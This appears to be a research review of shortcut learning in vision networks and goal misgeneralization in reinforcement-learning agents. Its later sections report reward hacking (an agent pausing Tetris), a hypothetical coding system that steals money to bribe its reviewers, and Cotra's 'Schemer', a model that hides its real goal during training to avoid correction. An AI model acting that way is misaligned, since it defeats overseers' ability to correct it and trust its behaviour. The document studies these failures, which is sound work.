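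A rule based only on texture would still be a shortcut under the 2020 definition, because it could do well on ImageNet but would fail on silhouettes. Steinmann and colleagues' definition is less useful here because it treats features as either relevant or not, so it can't describe a relevant feature that has too much influence. If fur is relevant to recognising a cat, then under this definition a network that relies on fur is not taking a shortcut, however little it uses shape. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* covers both kinds of case by describing models that favour one feature over another, such as texture over shape or background over foreground.

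Shape is not always the intended cue. Anyone telling dog breeds apart, for example, would want to use the coat. *What do neural networks learn in image classification* (2023) found that networks can take shortcuts based on shape as well as texture, depending on which simplifies the task. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the rule humans use is not always the goal either, since in medicine people may want a system that does better than they do.

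Texture bias is therefore a weaker example of a shortcut than the hospital in the pneumonia study. Texture is a legitimate cue, and ResNet-50 gives it more weight than people do when texture and shape conflict. But tests with silhouettes and smoothed photographs showed that the network doesn't rely on texture alone. The bias may do no harm in sorting ordinary photographs, but it matters for sketches or a car covered in snow.

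## Why does training settle on a shortcut rather than the intended rule?

When a shortcut and the intended rule both fit the training images, which one a network learns depends on inductive bias, meaning everything in a learning method that makes some solutions easier to learn than others. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues named four sources of it:

- The architecture favours some rules over others. Convolution, for instance, makes it hard to use an object's location.
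- The training data offer shortcuts, and collecting more data of the same kind rarely removes them.
- The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. The usual one for classifiers, cross-entropy, gives a network little reason to go on learning once it has found a simple rule that works.
- The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, tends to find simple functions. Large steps favour simple patterns that many images share, while small steps make it easier to learn complex patterns and to memorise.

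"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" compares shortcut learning to the linguists' "principle of least effort", by which speakers shorten "airplane" to "plane". The comparison doesn't explain what makes a rule easy for a network to learn, and researchers have since run experiments to try to find out.

### A model with two inputs

Logistic regression is small enough to work through by hand. The label *y* is +1 or −1, and the model computes a score $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and answers with its sign. Let the intended input be $x_1 = y$ and the shortcut $x_2 = 3y$. The larger scale stands for a cue that is easy to pick up, such as a pattern that fills the whole picture. With cross-entropy as the loss, each step of gradient descent changes a weight by

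$$\Delta w_i = \eta \cdot \text{mean}\left[\,p_{wrong} \cdot y x_i\,\right], \qquad p_{wrong} = \frac{1}{1+e^{yf}}$$

Here η is the step size and $p_{wrong}$ is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. This probability is 0.5 when both weights are zero and shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct label.

If both inputs are always right in training, $yx_1$ is 1 and $yx_2$ is 3 for every training example. Each step therefore adds three times as much to the shortcut's weight as to the intended input's, and the weights stay in a ratio of 1 to 3 however long training lasts. The shortcut input is also three times as large, so it contributes 9 to the score for every 1 from the intended input. When the two disagree in a new example, the model follows the shortcut.

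Now suppose the shortcut is wrong in 10% of the examples. With a step size of 1, the first step gives $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 0.5 \times 3 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 1.2$, so the shortcut outweighs the intended input by 3.6 to 0.5. After this step, $p_{wrong}$ is 1.6% on the ordinary examples and 96% on the exceptions. The exceptions therefore dominate the following steps, which raise $w_1$ and lower $w_2$. The intended input first outweighs the shortcut at the tenth step, so the model still relies on the shortcut if training stops earlier.

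### When longer training doesn't help

The exceptions correct this small model because it has no other way to fit them. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, gave a similar model 298 extra inputs of random noise. The shortcut was ten times as large as the intended input, and it was right for 90% of the training examples but only 10% of the test examples. After 50,000 passes through 1,000 training examples, the model classified all of them correctly, but fewer than 40% of the test examples. It had learned the shortcut and used the noise to memorise the exceptions.

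Memorising works because a long list of random numbers resembles itself far more than it resembles any other list. Squaring each of an exception's 298 noise values and adding up the squares gives about 298. Multiplying each value instead by the matching value from another example typically gives a total of only about 17, positive or negative. Adding an exception's noise values to the weights therefore corrects that exception and affects other examples much less.

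Puli and colleagues proved that, with a strong enough shortcut and enough noise inputs, gradient descent on cross-entropy ends up relying more on the shortcut than on the intended input. It approaches the max-margin solution, the smallest weights that classify every training example correctly by at least a fixed margin. The intended input alone could achieve that margin, but it would need larger weights. To fix this, they changed the loss to also penalise scores that are too high, which pushes all examples towards the same score. In this problem, only the intended input can produce equal scores.

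### Predictivity and availability

In these examples the shortcut's only advantage was its scale. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Katherine Hermann, who had led the 2019 study of texture bias, and three colleagues at Google separated two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

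The researchers generated data from two hidden numbers, a core cue that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut cue that matched it no more often than that. They spread both numbers over an input of 100 values. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its part of the input by a constant. In other experiments, they made the core cue harder to recover by passing it through layers of a random network.

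A good classifier should use both cues to some extent, so using the shortcut is not in itself a mistake. Hermann and her colleagues therefore compared each trained network with the best possible classifier for the same data:

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{network} - \text{reliance}_{optimal}$$

Reliance runs from −1, if the answers follow only the core cue, to 1, if they follow only the shortcut. The measurement used 900 points that covered every combination of the two cues, including those in which the cues conflict.

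When both cues were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. If its availability was high enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive, with a shortcut bias of 0.53 in one case. The bias was larger in deeper networks and in networks with nonlinear steps between their layers, such as setting negative sums to zero. Under several simplifying assumptions, Hermann and her colleagues proved that among very wide networks with one hidden layer, only nonlinear ones have an availability bias.

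The result for linear networks differs from that of the two-input example, which was also linear, because the data are different. When no combination of cues fits every example, a linear model has a single best set of weights, and tripling the size of an input only divides its best weight by three. In the two-input example, some weights fit every example perfectly, so the error can keep shrinking indefinitely and the scale of the inputs still matters.

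Availability also affects which cues networks use in images. A ResNet-18 trained to classify images of a circle and a square, each with a colour that carried one of the two cues, favoured the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. In photographs of birds pasted onto land or water, shrinking the background or removing its colour made networks rely more on the bird. A texture that covers the whole image also has the advantage of size, which fits the finding that white backgrounds weaken the preference for texture in cue-conflict images.

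### When every cue is equally good

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested which cue a network learns when all the cues are equally predictive. In their training sets, several cues always changed together, so any one of them was enough for a perfect score. The test images then mixed the cues. A small blue triangle might have the size of the first class, the shape of the second and the colour of the third, so the network's answer showed which cue it had learned.

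On images of simple figures, a fully connected network, a CNN and a vision transformer all classified by colour almost every time, in ten runs from different random starting weights. When colour was no longer informative, they relied on scale instead. On photographs of faces, where the cues were ethnicity, gender and age, all three architectures relied most on ethnicity. None of the three cues fully explained the networks' answers, so they probably also used a cue that nobody had labelled.

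Scimeca and colleagues measured each cue's complexity by looking for the smallest CNN of one type that could learn to identify it with less than 1% error on the training images. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even a network with 273,000 weights could not learn orientation to that standard. The CNN preferred the four cues in the same order, with colour first. They argue that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. To support this, they disturbed the weights of networks that already used shape, scale or orientation, then retrained them on the ambiguous images. When the disturbances were large enough, the networks switched to colour.

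Four cues are a small sample for a correlation, and the number of weights is only a rough measure of complexity. Still, the experiment shows that a network can come to rely on one cue even when it is no more accurate than the others.

### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, which helps to explain why huge networks don't just memorise their training data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that this tendency also has drawbacks. They measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes with it. A cue that is low for one class and high for the other needs one piece, while a cue along which the classes alternate in seven bands needs six.

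In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit at the top and a photograph below. One class paired the digit 0 with cars, and the other paired the digit 1 with trucks. ResNet-50 and three other CNNs learned only the digit. Randomly swapping the photographs had no effect on their answers, although a CNN trained on the photographs alone could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time.

The preference persisted even when it reduced accuracy on an ordinary i.i.d. test. Shah and colleagues combined a simple cue that allowed 95% accuracy with many seven-band cues that each allowed 100%. Fully connected networks scored 98–100% on the training data but only 94–95% on new examples, and scrambling the seven-band cues didn't change their answers. The networks had apparently memorised the exceptions to the simple cue, much like the model of Puli and colleagues. Without the simple cue, the same networks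 learned the seven-band cues and scored 100%. Training several networks and combining their answers didn't solve the problem, because each had learned the same simple cue.

Simplicity is easy to define for these data sets, but not for ordinary photographs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) criticised the earlier work for lacking a general definition and supplied one, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. Texture is also not obviously simpler than shape. In the 2019 experiments with large letters made of small ones, CNNs learned the large letters at least as well as the small ones.

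### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes what networks learn, and in *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) proposed a reason why they then fail to learn anything else. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which found that frequent features slow down the learning of rare ones.

The two-input model shows the mechanism. If both inputs are always right, the first step gives weights of 0.5 and 1.5 and a score of 5 on the correct side, which leaves $p_{wrong}$ at 0.7%. The next step therefore adds only 0.007 to the intended input's weight. Without the shortcut, $p_{wrong}$ would still be 38% and the same step would add 0.38, more than fifty times as much. The shortcut has used up the error from which the model could have learned the intended rule. Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation by the end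 result:

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

Here $s_1$ is the strength of one feature in the training data and $z_2^*$ is the trained network's response to another. Strengthening the first feature weakens the response to the second. This has been proved for two overlapping features of unequal strength in a simplified, very wide network. Animals show a similar effect, called blocking. Once an animal has learned that a flash of light predicts food, it sometimes fails to learn that a new signal predicts food equally well.

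Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can learn to follow the arrows and then has no error left to learn chess from. They think the problem is that the network stops there, not that it learns the arrows. Their remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty for large scores, so the network can't remove all the error by becoming very confident in one feature.

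They tested it on coloured digits, where the colour usually matched the label in training but was usually wrong in the test. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained without colour. The comparison favours the penalty, because they used the test conditions to choose its strength. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them, while colour predicted 80–90% in training. The ordinary network relied on the more accurate cue, and starvation is not needed to explain that.

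Celebrity photographs were a better test because they show hair colour. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the images used to train networks to recognise blond hair. Accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

### Is the choice predictable?

Networks trained in the same way often learn different shortcuts, so simplicity alone doesn't determine which one a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on an i.i.d. test. They varied details such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights, in systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. The resulting models had nearly equal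 i.i.d. scores but differed on tests designed to reveal what they relied on.

They distinguish underspecification from cases where the data reward the shortcut. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the picture, so the most accurate model for those pictures had to use it. Every copy trained on those pictures should then have the same fault. With underspecification, a model that used the intended rule would score just as well, but nothing in the training procedure selects it.

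The evidence suggests that chance has more influence on which cue a network learns in some conditions than in others. Scimeca and colleagues used cues that differed greatly in complexity and got the same ranking of cues across runs. But the 15 copies of Inception that Ritter and colleagues trained on ordinary photographs varied considerably in shape bias. Chance probably matters more when several cues are about equally easy to learn, as they may be in photographs.

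Researchers also disagree about margins, the distances between training examples and the boundary that separates the classes. Puli and colleagues attribute shortcuts to the drive towards a large margin. Shah and colleagues observe that a classifier with a truly large margin would combine all the cues, and that networks fail to find it. Both could be true if, as Pezeshki and colleagues suggest, a network can have a large margin among its internal features but a small one in the image itself. The choice of measure matters here too, since *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* objects that "strength" in the theory of gradient starvation mixes predictivity with availability.

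### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

If an easier cue keeps a network from learning the others, removing it may only make the network rely on the next easiest, as scale replaced colour in the experiment with simple figures. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* tested this on composite pictures of cars. The task was to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background matched the type of car 95% of the time, and so did an extra object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The table shows how much accuracy changed when one or both cues didn't match the car. For the middle three rows, the researchers rebalanced the training set using labels for one or both shortcuts.

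| Training | Accuracy with usual cues | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Balanced by background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Balanced by object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Balanced by both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Removing either shortcut made the network rely much more on the other. Balancing by background still nearly halved the drop in accuracy when both cues were misleading. Balancing by both worked but left few pictures to train on, since only 0.25% had both an unusual background and an unusual object. The researchers' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image and combines their outputs. It did best overall, but it requires knowing the shortcuts in advance.

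In ordinary training, the network learned the two shortcuts, the background and the object, at different times. After one pass through the data, its answers matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Methods that identify a shortcut by what a network learns first can therefore miss the one it learns next.

The same researchers found an unexpected shortcut in ImageNet, a Chinese watermark on many training photographs of cartons. Adding a similar watermark to every test image cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Retraining the network's last layer on images with altered textures made it rely less on texture but apparently more on the watermark, which now raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three images, and the evidence from the cars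 is much stronger. Spectral decoupling also gave mixed results. It roughly halved the drop for cars when both cues were misleading, but left reliance on texture unchanged in the ImageNet experiment.

### A case for blaming the architecture

Most of these explanations concern the data, the loss or the optimiser. In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) argues that texture bias comes from convolution itself, because small filters favour local detail and pooling discards the exact positions that define a shape. In the paper's case study, networks learned to tell striped squares from dotted circles, at random sizes and positions, and could use either shape or texture to do so. When Kayyam swapped the textures, a CNN classified the images by texture and ignored shape. It also did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

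But a vision transformer and a plain fully connected network, which has no filters or pooling, followed texture too. That result counts against convolution as the main cause and fits an explanation based on availability at least as well. Training on Stylized-ImageNet had also made ResNet-50 favour shape without changing its architecture. Kayyam replies that such training changes a network's behaviour but leaves the underlying mechanism intact, so the preference for texture returns when conditions change.

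With the same data and loss, a version of the CNN that allowed fewer units to be active at once relied more on shape. Architecture therefore has some influence, which is consistent with the 2020 list of sources. The improvement did not carry over to textured versions of two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

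## Is goal misgeneralization the same failure in an agent?

A wrong rule can do more damage in a system that acts than in a classifier that gives wrong labels, because the system can use everything else it has learned to carry the rule out. Most research on this problem uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent takes actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward for some of the results. Training adjusts the agent's network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called the agent's policy.

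*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that kept their skills in a new setting but pursued the wrong goal. It cites the Tübingen paper "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" to explain why an agent might learn a proxy, meaning a goal that correlates with the intended one in training. The proxy may depend on features that the network's inductive bias favours, or it may offer reward more often. Lee Sharkey, one of the three lead authors, was at the University of Tübingen and devised the paper's best-known experiment, though none of the vision researchers co-wrote it.

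### Wrong goal or lost skill?

An agent trained to maximise a reward *R* may earn little of it in an o.o.d. setting because it no longer does anything sensible. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure of capability generalization. In goal misgeneralization, the agent still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward, *R′*.

To make "appears to optimise" precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

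$$p_{agt}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{dev}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first sum covers the rewards *R* that an agent might be pursuing. The second covers "devices" *d*, which are fixed rules for turning an observation into an action. η weights each candidate by how plausible it is beforehand. If the reward is low but $p_{agt}$ is on average the larger of the two, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization.

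The researchers tested this on a 20 × 20 grid. The formula gave a probability above 99.9% that paths leading straight to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, compared with 7% for mostly random paths. The researchers built these paths themselves, so the result shows only that the formula separates clear cases. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments, and in their video-game experiments they inferred the goals from the agents' behaviour.

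In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) defined the failure for any learning system. (Rohin Shah, the first author, is not the Shah of the simplicity-bias experiments.) A model is capable of a task if people can tune it to do the task well more quickly than they could train a model from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already performs the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model trained with correct feedback is capable of the intended task in a new setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal. The definition does not require the model to represent the goal internally or to want to achieve it.

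Their main example is an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. In training, a partner bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck, a loss of capability. When they replaced the partner with one that took a wrong order, the agent steered past the obstacles and followed the new partner, collecting penalties along the way, even though its input included the rewards it had just received. Doing nothing would usually have earned 0 or 1, so the agent's skill made the result worse.

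### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places in test levels, the agents still ran competently to the end and generally ignored the coin. As with the stars and moons, two rules fitted the training data perfectly, and the network learned the one based on location.

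The number of coins collected is a poor measure of this failure, because an agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for a crude policy that always moved or jumped to the right. They think the agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and pits. Shah and colleagues repeated the original experiment with another training method and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's reward. Like the BagNets on ImageNet, these controls measure how well a system can score without the intended cue.

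The agent was close to being able to do the intended task. Armstrong and colleagues, some of them at the company Aligned AI, gave an agent experience of the new levels without rewards. Their proprietary method used this experience to produce two candidate goals, from which a person would pick the right one. After 100,000 further training steps, compared with 200 million for the standard agent, it collected 71.7% of the coins. That roughly meets Shah and colleagues' test of capability.

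A few exceptions in training can also make an agent more likely to pursue the intended goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often. The share needed varies between games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games and found that one needed about 1% of levels in which the proxy and the intended goal differed, while the other two needed about 10%. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied language-model agents that choose tools by superficial cues in the prompt, and found that the shortcut largely disappeared once the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80%.

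Rare exceptions in training may not be enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. Let the total reward for a level lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which the two goals require different behaviour. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If training can stop at any agent whose average reward is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a version of this result, which shows that goal misgeneralization is possible under these conditions but not that it is likely.

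One proposed remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most regret, meaning the largest gap between its reward and the best possible one. An agent pursuing the wrong goal has high regret in levels where that goal differs from the intended one, so those levels appear more often in training. In a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, the agent needed exceptions in only 1% of levels to learn the intended goal, instead of about 10%. The method needs good estimates of regret, and in the most complex game one version did worse than ordinary training. It also needs a reward that is correct in the unusual levels, which designers can't always guarantee.

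### Which proxy did the CoinRun agent learn?

"Run to the right" and "reach the end wall" both describe the CoinRun agent's behaviour. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time.

The agent's network has two parts, an actor that chooses the actions and a critic that predicts future reward and helps to train the actor. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to it. The critic had therefore learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Either could be called "the agent's goal", but only moving right predicts what the agent does.

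### A cue conflict in a maze

In CoinRun, the agent could follow either the coin or its location. Langosco and colleagues ran a second experiment with two visual cues, colour and shape. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (in 102 trials, leaving out mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem).

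This is a cue conflict for an agent, but the cues are on two separate objects instead of combined in one picture. The design is closest to Ritter and colleagues' test, which used separate shape and colour matches. Their CNN favoured shape, whereas the maze agent favoured colour. The Tübingen formula, with colour in place of texture, would give the agent a shape bias of 11%.

Training had favoured neither choice, since every goal was a yellow line. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines. If the designers had wanted yellow things, the agent would have generalised correctly.

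Researchers now run similar tests on robots. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robots that are given instructions in words and trained on data where each task tends to appear with its own irrelevant visual cue. The test swaps the cues. The "shortcut rate" is the share of all test episodes in which the robot attempts the cue's task instead of the instructed one. Because the total includes episodes where the robot does neither task, the rate avoids the main weakness of the shape-bias formula.

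### The preference for colour under closer inspection

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found a flaw in the maze. The game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished from the shrunken picture about half the time, and the gem about a fifth of the time. An agent can't choose an object that is missing from its input, so the 89% figure is weak evidence of a preference for colour.

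They built a smaller maze in which both objects stayed visible and trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the training levels. Most agents also preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many went to it while others still went to the gem.

The explanation lies in how computers store colour. A picture reaches the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together. On a black background, the objects therefore appear as follows:

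| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

A red line does not show up in the green channel, so an agent that detects its goal through that channel goes to the gem. When the same agent is given a green line and a yellow gem, it goes to the line, which looks identical to its training goal in the green channel. The agent would seem to prefer colour in the first test and shape in the second, although it had not changed.

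Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and let them choose between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, and this choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the channel explains much of that preference but not all of it. They also trained agents on a red line, which appears only in the red channel. A yellow line looks identical in that channel, but about half the agents chose a red gem over the yellow line, and the researchers could not say why.

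Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Someone who trained and tested a few agents would almost certainly have missed it.

### When shape wins

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used mazes in which each object filled a square of 16 × 16 pixels, so its shape was easier to make out. They trained 298 agents, each on one goal object or on two in succession, and some with a distracting object in the maze. Each goal object had a colour (red, blue or black) and a shape (cross, plus, ring or diamond). They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair.

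The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a score, similar to a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs that weren't near-ties.

Shape usually outweighed colour, but the particular shape and colour mattered. Brown and Young fitted a small model of how training on one object changes an agent's preference for others. In this model, the cross had a strength of 8.9, the ring and the plus 6.1 each, blue 4.8, red 4.5, the diamond 3.5 and black, the colour of the walls, 1.6. For an agent that starts with no preferences and trains fully on object *a*, the value of another object *b* is

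$$v(b) = v(a)\,\frac{s(a,b)}{s(a,a)}$$

where *s* is the similarity of two objects, added up from the strengths of their cues and the model's estimates of how training on one cue affects another. After training on a red cross, a blue cross has 63% of the red cross's value and a red diamond only 29%, so shape wins. After training on a red diamond, a blue diamond has 42% and a red ring 47%, so colour is slightly ahead. The real agent trained on a red diamond went further than the model, with a strong preference for red objects and a weak one for diamonds.

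Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. One trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a cue, the agent's preference for that cue grew stronger and it learned the new cue less well. An agent that moved from a red diamond to a red cross developed a stronger preference for red, but its preference for the cross shape was much weaker than that of an agent trained on the red cross alone. Brown and Young compare this with gradient starvation, in which a network that already performs well using one cue has little error left from which to learn another.

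The full model predicted the preferred object in 88% of pairs, against 77% for a version that used only the latest goal. A version that used both goals but ignored their order reached 87%, so order made little difference overall. However, Brown and Young trained only one copy of each agent, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek had shown that the random seed alone can reverse a preference. The averages over many agents are therefore more reliable than the comparison between the red cross and the red diamond.

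### Can anyone predict the proxy?

The maze studies differ on whether agents follow colour or shape because the result depends on the object's size in pixels, the colour encoding, the particular shape and the earlier training. These all affect how easily a network can pick up a cue, which *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* had called availability in vision models. A designer who listed likely proxies by what seems simple to a person would probably not have thought of the green channel.

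Measurements on similar agents gave much better predictions. Brown and Young fitted their model only to agents trained on one goal, but it also predicted the choices of agents trained on two goals far better than guessing. However, the model needed data from many agents in a toy maze. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that retraining a frontier model many times with different seeds would be infeasible, so anyone who studies the model from a single training run can't be sure that another run would produce the same preferences.

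### How reward hacking differs

Geirhos and colleagues included agents in their 2020 account of shortcuts. Their example is an algorithm meant to learn Tetris that instead learned to pause the game so that it never lost. They treat such reward hacking as a shortcut in the reward function.

In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, the reward is correct in every situation where the agent received it during training, but those situations are consistent with more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from reward hacking by scoring the unwanted behaviour with the original reward. Pausing Tetris is reward hacking because it scores well, whereas running past the coin scores badly and so counts as goal misgeneralization. By this test, goal misgeneralization is closer than reward hacking to the shortcuts of image classifiers, whose labels are mostly correct.

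| | What the system learns | Was the feedback correct? | How the failure shows | What harm can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut in a classifier | A rule that links an unintended cue to a label | Usually | Wrong labels on o.o.d. images | Bad decisions by people who rely on the labels |
| Goal misgeneralization | A policy that capably pursues a proxy | Yes | Skilful behaviour with low reward in a new setting | Skilled action towards an unwanted result |
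| Reward hacking | Behaviour that exploits a flaw in the reward | No | High reward without the intended result, even in training | Unwanted results that the score hides |
| Lost capability | A policy that works only in familiar conditions | Yes | Low reward and no coherent behaviour | Accidents |

The distinction is harder to apply when people supply the feedback. Shah and colleagues discuss the language model InstructGPT, which gave advice on shoplifting. They could not tell whether it had misgeneralized or whether its human raters had rewarded such answers.

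Shortcuts can also affect how an agent acts rather than what it pursues. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization as learning a shortcut reward function rather than a shortcut policy. *Bad Habits* (2023) studies shortcut policies. An agent that always takes the same route can work out where it is from the time elapsed instead of from its surroundings. The agent's own habit creates this correlation between time and position, which has no counterpart in a fixed set of photographs. If something pushes the agent off its route, it misjudges its position and may no longer act competently, even though its goal stays the same.

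The argument that goal misgeneralization can do greater harm rests on the agent's competence, since an agent that can reach many states can also reach very bad ones. The agent that follows the wrong partner among the spheres is a small example. Shah and colleagues extend the argument to a hypothetical programming system that pursues human approval of its code and eventually steals money to bribe the reviewers, a story they consider quite implausible in its details. They also acknowledge that researchers designed many of the known examples to fail, so the examples are weak evidence of how often goal misgeneralization happens in practice.

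### Can a classifier have a goal?

Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't mention actions or rewards, so it can apply to a classifier, and they list several such cases. In one, researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which every wolf was in snow, and it then answered "wolf" whenever there was snow. Its behaviour is consistent with the goal of detecting snow. The definition also requires that someone could quickly tune the classifier to tell the animals apart, but the only capability they list is "image feature detection", which is too vague to show whether it meets this requirement.

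Their pneumonia example fits the definition less well. They describe the network's misgeneralized goal as detecting the hospital, but Zech and colleagues' network had also learned something about pneumonia itself. The definition doesn't cover a network that learned both.

Texture bias meets one of Shah and colleagues' conditions for goal misgeneralization but not another. Mummadi and colleagues got more shape answers by adjusting only the strength of existing features, which suggests that the networks are capable of using shape in Shah and colleagues' sense. But when Hermann and colleagues repeated the cue-conflict test, ResNet-50 named the texture in only 48% of the images. This is far above chance, but Shah and colleagues look for near-optimal performance before they attribute a goal, so "name the texture" is a poor description of what the network does.

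Even where a classifier meets every condition, its "goal" is little more than another name for its decision rule. An agent's behaviour gives more evidence of a goal. The maze agents trained with cheese in one corner reached that corner in new mazes by different sequences of moves, which a fixed habit would not explain. A classifier answers in one step, so we cannot separate what it pursues from what it can do by watching it reach the same result in different ways. This is partly why Langosco and colleagues chose reinforcement learning, where capability roughly corresponds to knowing how the environment works and the goal to the reward. In image classification, the two are hard to separate.

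## What do the vision results imply for language models and their alignment?

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have used experiments on colour and shape to argue that a powerful model could acquire a goal nobody chose. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, illustrated this with invented objects called "thneebs". The reader sees some red thneebs, then has to pick another thneeb from two new objects, one with the same shape and one with the same colour. People choose by shape, but Cotra expects a neural network trained on the red thneebs to choose by colour. She points out that this would not be an error in logic, because the examples fit both rules. In her account, training finds the colour rule first because it is easier, and there is then little pressure to find another, much as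 in gradient starvation.

She applies the same reasoning to an imagined model that designs drugs and is rewarded through human approval. Early in training, a better grasp of physics and chemistry nearly always leads to better drugs and so to more approval. The model may therefore acquire a drive to understand physics, if that is easier to find in training than a drive to win approval. It becomes dangerous if it then works out that it is in training and hides its real goal so that further training won't change it. Cotra calls such a model a "Schemer".

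The thneeb example is relevant only to the first step, the choice of a proxy, and even there it doesn't show which goal would be easy to find. Cotra acknowledges that optimists expect a model that answers every question honestly to be as easy to find as the one that recognises red, while pessimists expect it to be as hard to find as the one that recognises the shape.

### Colour is not texture

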